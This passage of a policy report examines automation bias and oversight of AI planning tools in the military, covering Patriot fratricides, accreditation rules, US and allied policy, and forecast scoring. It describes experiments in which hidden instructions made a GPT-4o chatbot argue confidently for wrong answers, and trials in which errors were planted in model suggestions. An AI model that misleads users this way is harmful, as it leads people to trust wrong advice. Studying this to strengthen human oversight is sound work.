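People seem far more willing to accept wrong answers from a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

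| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

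The same numbers give some support to using the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those working alone. On these figures, access would improve the average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. The average would be a poor guide for a commander if the chatbot's rare mistakes were also the most harmful.

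Professionals make the same mistake on work they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases, with GPT-4o's suggestions available. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If their scores on the three cases without errors were unaffected, they lost about 28 points on the other three. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

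### Deadlines, training, displayed confidence and explanations

There is little clear evidence that deadlines make automation bias worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more heavily hidden aircraft. Shaw and Nave found that people kept adopting the chatbot's wrong answers under time pressure, and also when they were paid for correct answers and told how they had done. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes earlier findings on time limits as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. A fall from 80% to 40% in the share of bad proposals caught is therefore a plausible case to plan for, but nobody has measured such a fall in a headquarters.

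Training alone is a weak safeguard. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may have helped, but it didn't help enough.

Displayed confidence affects people even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but these labels had no connection with whether the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the "tested" advisers and 4.6% with the others, while the labels made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration, but the cadets' behaviour would have been sensible only if the labels were accurate. A vendor's claim of "extensive testing" could lead the same cadets to trust a poor system.

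Explanations can make over-reliance worse. According to a research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce it only when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. A planning tool would probably have the same effect if users could accept a plan with one click but had to write a reason for rejecting it.

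Many of these experiments may exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Several of the remaining studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Officers have stronger reasons to be careful, although the doctors' results suggest that expertise isn't always enough.

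### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it labels as threats. Its software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. This was a classification error rather than a projection error. The aircraft was already in the air, and another sensor might have identified it correctly. Nobody can check a projected battle that way because it hasn't happened yet, so the Patriot crew had an easier task in principle than a commander with a projection.

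The Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for identifying a missile were very broad, because they were based on missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Tornado's equipment for answering friend-or-foe queries had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, and the Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of query. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms.

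Commanders responded by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that a person could check before anything fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this check failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

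The second look gave people a chance to intervene, but the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the software would do next. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unjustified because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise traces over-reliance to technical design and organisations as well as to individual users.

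The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two wrong engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When real threats are this rare, even a very small error rate produces a large share of false alarms, and a crew trained for heavy missile attacks will expect few of them.

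### Loss of skill

A person can overrule a machine only if they can still do enough of its job to see the mistake. Some of the skills that Patriot officers needed to follow the wider air battle had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing attributed this to 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, so automation wasn't the only cause.

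Hawley adds that the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War. He argues that automation often requires more expertise, because the operator has to understand both the situation and how the software will react to it. Simulators help less than people expect, because the extreme cases in which someone must intervene are the hardest to reproduce. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

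Planning staffs could lose skill in the same way. An officer who has not wargamed a crossing by hand for two years may no longer notice that 0.95 is an odd figure for a feint. Pierre Vandier, a French admiral who leads NATO's work on future forces, has warned that officers must stay able to criticise what AI shows them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, which quotes him, found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring such effects. A command could monitor them with little effort by having its staff plan without the software every few months and comparing the results over time.

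### Tired people and freed time

Leaving more to human judgement has also led to deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the same case to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Both accounts can be true if the system had the right data but displayed it in a way that was easy to misread.

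In some fights, careful human review isn't possible. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented another wrong engagement, and luckily no more missiles came. But Hawley thinks it made Patriot ineffective, because permission to fire would often have arrived too late to stop a missile.

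A planning staff has more time, and software could add to it by taking over routine work. Nadibaidze and colleagues list greater speed and scale among the possible advantages of such systems, including for the protection of civilians. The benefit depends on commanders using the saved time for judgement. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, pressure grows to find more targets faster. If a staff goes from reviewing 10 targets an hour to 60, the time for each falls from six minutes to one.

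A controlled trial could settle much of this disagreement. Experienced staffs would work through the same problems under realistic deadlines and sleep loss. Some would plan alone, others would review a program's advice, and the organisers would score the program's advice without human review. The advice would be wrong about as often as it is in real use, and in the ways an enemy would try to cause. The organisers would vary the deadline without changing the problem, weight each error by the harm it would do, and record what people did with any time they saved. Review would be a formality if it did not improve on the program's unreviewed advice, and the program would not be ready if staffs caused less harm working alone.

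The trial should also count the dangers that everyone missed. Kahn and colleagues could measure only how people responded to advice they received, not whether they missed a danger because the machine gave no warning.

### Faster ways to check

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research suggesting that people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The experiments on aircraft and puzzles are consistent with this, though the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. In the aircraft tests, everyone had to answer first, and people followed wrong advice in no more than about a fifth of cases. In the puzzle tests, people who chose to consult the chatbot followed wrong advice in four-fifths of cases. Answering first takes only seconds. If the commander at the river writes down 0.6 for the downstream crossing and the software then shows 0.90, he should look for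 the reason for the gap before choosing either number, because he may be the one who is wrong.

How the software presents uncertainty determines what its users can ask about. The 0.90 for the downstream crossing depends mainly on the guess about the feint, and a screen could show that figure in several ways.

| Display | What it tells the commander |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | nothing about what the figure depends on |
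| 0.84 to 0.96, from 100 simulation runs | how far luck in the runs could have moved the figure |
| 0.48 to 0.90, if the feint's chance is between 0.5 and 0.95 | how much one doubtful guess matters |
| Better than the ford only if the feint has at least a 79% chance | which guess to question, and what value would change the decision |

The range from the simulation runs may be the most misleading of the four displays, because it leaves out the feint. The last display is probably the most useful in a hurry, because it replaces a question about the whole battle with one that an intelligence officer can discuss in a minute. This fits the finding that explanations help when they are easy to check. None of these experiments tested such displays on commanders.

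A second check helps if it is independent of the first. In the example with 70% valid proposals, one careful reviewer who catches 80% of the bad ones leaves 8% of accepted proposals bad. Two such reviewers would together catch 96% and cut that share to about 2%. Two hurried reviewers who each catch 40% would leave it at about 15%, worse than one careful reviewer. A staff short of time would therefore do better to review fewer proposals carefully than to review every proposal twice in a hurry. A second officer who sees the first one's approval, or who looks at the same faulty radar track, is not checking independently and may add almost nothing.

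Other software can do part of the checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured light for each case, based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of these additions helped. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves.

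### When waiting is worth more than a faster answer

The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew couldn't know that, and if the track had been a real missile, they might have died because they waited. Waiting is worthwhile when new information could change the decision and the expected gain from changing it is larger than the harm from the delay.

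Suppose the brigade can begin its feint at the bridge and keep both other crossings open until a drone shows whether the enemy's reserve has taken the bait. The staff now thinks that the feint has a 0.8 chance of working. If the commander chooses immediately, the downstream crossing has a 0.76 chance of success and the ford 0.75. If he waits for a reliable report, he can cross downstream when the feint has worked, with a 0.95 chance of success, and use the ford when it hasn't:

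0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91

Waiting for the report adds 0.15 to the chance of success. If every ten minutes of delay lowers that chance by 0.03 because more enemy troops are arriving, it is worth his waiting up to 50 minutes. If the feint actually has a 0.95 chance of working, waiting raises the chance of success only from 0.90 to 0.94, and the report has to arrive within about 12 minutes to be worth the delay.

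Faster software can free up time for this delay. A staff that gets its plan 18 minutes sooner, roughly the gap between people and tools in DASH-3, could spend those minutes waiting for the drone. Rerunning the same projection with the same guess about the feint would tell it almost nothing new. Speed is worth more than waiting when no useful report can arrive before the deadline, when every likely report would leave the choice unchanged, or when the enemy gains more from each minute than the brigade does. All three conditions usually hold for an incoming ballistic missile, but a river crossing may meet none.

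## What tests and rules apply before a system is used?

A staff with an hour to plan a river crossing can't find out whether its combat model is any good, so somebody has to do that before the software reaches the headquarters. The US armed forces call this work verification, validation and accreditation. According to Youngblood, the Pentagon told its services in 1994 to address the credibility of their simulations, and it issued a detailed instruction in 1996. The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024).

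### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks that a program does what its designers specified. If the specification has tanks fording a river at 5 km/h and the program moves them at 50 km/h, verification should catch the mistake. Validation compares the model with the real world, and would show whether tanks ford such a river at 5 km/h. A program that solves Lanchester's equations correctly would pass verification but could still fail validation. Accreditation is an official's decision that the model is acceptable for a stated use.

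Several organisations share responsibility for validation. Each service has final authority over how shared models represent its own forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has that authority for foreign forces. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain. In the river example, the Army would be responsible for the brigade, the Defense Intelligence Agency for Red and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for the banks. The organisation that uses the model must then make sure that an authorised official has accredited it. The instruction covers data as well as models, but none of these bodies can validate the 0.95 for the feint in advance, because an officer enters it on the night.

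Officials approve a model for one specific use because an error that is harmless for one purpose can make its results unusable for another. If a model predicts twice the actual losses for every plan, an official could reasonably accredit it for comparing crossings, but not for deciding how many hospital beds to set up. The statement of intended use has to describe the type of problem, how people will run the model and what kind of output they will use.

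The record must name the model's version, the sources and dates of its data, its assumptions and limitations, and whoever approved it. The amount of checking can vary with the risk. The minimum requirements do not include a numerical estimate of uncertainty, so an official can accredit a model without knowing how far off its results are likely to be. The requirement also does not guarantee that models are checked in practice, since few combat models have a published validation.

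### Why general-purpose models don't fit

The instruction defines a model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. A language model that plays an enemy commander seems to meet that definition, but one that drafts Blue's plan may not, even though its draft could affect the decision just as much. A separate Pentagon manual from December 2024, listed in AFACPO's *Documents Under Review*, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

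Even where the instruction applies, it is hard to write one statement of intended use for a program that summarises reports, drafts orders and estimates losses. Good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence about the others. CSET warns that systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators, and that AI tends to fail in settings that differ from its training data.

Frequent updates add to the work, but probably not beyond what the Pentagon can afford. Suppose a model gives valid answers about 97% of the time on one task, and testers want to measure that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. They need about

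1.96² × 0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 280 test problems

Twenty tasks would need 5,600 test problems. If an expert takes 20 minutes to mark each answer, every new version needs about 1,870 hours of marking, or roughly 12 full-time experts if a version arrives every month. The harder problem is that officers can type in any question, including ones nobody wrote a test for.

One remedy is to have a combat model calculate the forecast instead of the language model, as GenWar does with AFSIM. Officials can then accredit the combat model for a stated use and retest only the language model's translation when the language model changes.

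### The Pentagon's rules for AI

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out decision support systems, including those that recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this gap to a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision. A program that selects 1,000 targets for officers to approve therefore needs no senior review under this directive, although a drone that selects its own target may need one.

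The U.S. Congress partly addressed the gap in December 2025 with *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team by 1 June 2026, finish a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027 and assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and periods for validating models. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

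A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 Pentagon users a year and either a compromise could do serious damage or it affects an information system already classed as high-impact. Maven would easily pass the user threshold, but a specialised planning tool with 60 users would not, even if they planned the most dangerous operations. The section also doesn't require the Pentagon to withdraw a system that performs badly.

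In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for the newest commercial models to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The memo lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The instruction on validation is not a statute, so the board could presumably waive it, but it can't waive section 1533, which is one. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He measures success by speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. Effect on the mission could include the accuracy of projections, but the memo doesn't mention it.

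On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also ordered the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment "while maintaining rigorous oversight", but did not specify who would provide that oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that accountability stays within the military chain of command. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a policy shift from caution to speed, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as a sign of more caution.

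Committees in both houses of Congress have drafted further rules for the 2027 defence act. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would extend the directive to software that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including planning tools. This would close almost all of the gap in the directive's coverage. The Senate version would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the office that would have to test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

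The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill when it was printed on 8 December, so none of this was law yet.

### NATO, Britain and China

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. Under the reliability principle, each application should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. This is close to the American idea of accreditation and is hard to apply to general-purpose models for the same reason. The strategy leaves the detailed procedures to others.

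The British Ministry of Defence issued its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including decision support as well as weapons, so on paper Britain has no gap like the one in Directive 3000.09. It also requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

China set out its public position on military AI in a 2021 paper for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. The paper called on governments to develop the technology prudently and keep the relevant weapons under human control, but set no test that a planning program must pass. China's armed forces may have detailed internal rules, as they do for much else, but outsiders can't judge them from a statement of principles.

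### What the law expects of a commander

The law of armed conflict has no special rules for projections. The main provision that applies is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

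"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty depends on how much time the commander has. A commander whose bridge is under artillery fire can check less than a commander working through a planned target list. Faster software may increase what the law requires. If a program can compare a target with current public maps in seconds, a commander will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check.

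Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what happened later. In the standard example, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to lay waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they never did. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge, because the danger could have looked real to him at the time.

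Applied to software, this standard would protect a commander who reasonably relied on a projection that turned out wrong. It would probably protect him less if he could have checked the accreditation record and it showed that nobody had approved the model for that use. These duties protect civilians, so a commander does not breach them by losing half a brigade to a bad projection, though he may have to answer to his own army.

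The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that decision support systems can help commanders, who must assess information from all available sources. In its view, a commander who relies on a single system's output to decide that a target is lawful is unlikely to have met that obligation. The ICRC insists that people make the legal judgements, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive. It urges particular caution about software that predicts or recommends, and it wants designers to let users compare the output with another source and to leave them time to think.

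A database that Maven itself used would not be an independent second source for checking Maven's output.

### Review first or field first

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI recommends targets or lethal force. They also want readable logs of how the system reached its output, and a legal review of the system. One reason for such controls, according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute in Air & Space Forces Magazine, is that the many specialists on an ordinary planning team check one another, and software that replaces them removes those checks.

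Naming someone as responsible doesn't help much if that person has a minute per target and can't see the inputs. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that without ways to enforce accountability, the new law could preserve only the appearance of human control.

People who want faster fielding argue that waiting does harm. If software gets ammunition to a battery a day sooner, it may save soldiers who would otherwise die during a year of reviews. Some evidence also comes only from using the software. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends putting the tools into command centres during real operations so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, worries that restrictions will stay in place after the software has improved.

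A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a tool would save five lives a month in a war, and testing it takes three months. The delay costs 15 lives. If there is a 10% chance that the tool has a fault that would kill 200 people, and testing would catch 80% of such faults, the test saves

0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 lives

The two figures are almost equal, so small changes in the guesses could make either one larger. In peacetime the delay causes almost no deaths, while the fault could still kill 200 people when war comes. The case for skipping tests is therefore weak if an army can test the tool before it has to fight.

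A staff can also run a new program alongside its own planning without acting on the output. This provides much of the evidence that supporters of fielding the program want, at far less risk. But it provides evidence about accuracy only if someone records the program's projections and compares them with what happened.

### Keeping score

The record for the river crossing could be short.

| Entry | Example |
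|---|---|
| Event, defined in advance | two battalions across by 06:00 with under 20% of vehicles lost |
| Probability | 0.90 |
| Doubtful inputs | feint works: 0.95, intelligence officer's judgement at 21:40 |
| Software | versions of the combat model and language model, with all settings and instructions |
| Other plans | ford 0.75, bridge 0.60 |
| Later changes | crossing began 40 minutes early |
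| Result | entered by someone outside the planning staff |

The software could fill in most of this automatically. Analysts would then calculate Brier scores and check calibration. Even 20 cases rated at 0.9 can be informative. If the true success rate is 0.9, there is only about a 4% chance of 15 or fewer successes in 20 independent cases. If it is 0.7, the chance is about 76%. Cases from the same week against the same enemy share many errors, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent cases.

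A brigade won't have 20 river crossings to score, but its staff makes smaller projections every day, such as when a convoy will arrive or where an enemy company will be in an hour. Scoring these projections builds up cases quickly and shows which kinds of input are poor. If feints given a 0.95 chance of success work half the time, the staff knows to correct that estimate. Storing the inputs also lets testers run old cases through each new version, provided that the new model wasn't trained on the results.

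No armed force is publicly known to score its battle projections this way. The nearest precedent is in intelligence work, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts for *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The forecasts were well calibrated, though the analysts tended to be too cautious. The results don't carry over to combat software because the forecasts were human judgements about politics and security, but the study shows that a government can keep such a record.

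Lawfare reports that the 2026 defence act requires each US intelligence agency to track how well its AI systems work. The incident database in the Senate's draft would be less useful for calibration, because it would collect failures and near misses without counting the projections that came true. Analysts couldn't tell from it whether ten failures came from 20 projections or 2,000.

Even a complete record can't show how a plan that wasn't carried out would have ended, and no rule can change that. If the brigade always crosses downstream instead of at the ford and succeeds 18 times in 20, the projected 0.90 chance of success looks well calibrated. But the record would be the same whether the ford would have worked all 20 times or only ten. The record also can't show how the original plan would have ended if a commander changes it halfway across.

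The optimizer's curse also distorts the record, because staffs tend to carry out the plan with the highest score. Analysts who saw only those plans would conclude that the model was too optimistic, even if its errors averaged zero across all the plans it scored.

Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence on reliability, because organisers can start the same fight several times and assign plans at random. In war, staffs can score projections of outcomes that depend little on their own choice of plan, such as the height of a river at dawn. They can also score a projection of where the enemy's reserve will be at midnight, as long as their own side has not yet done anything to which the enemy could react.
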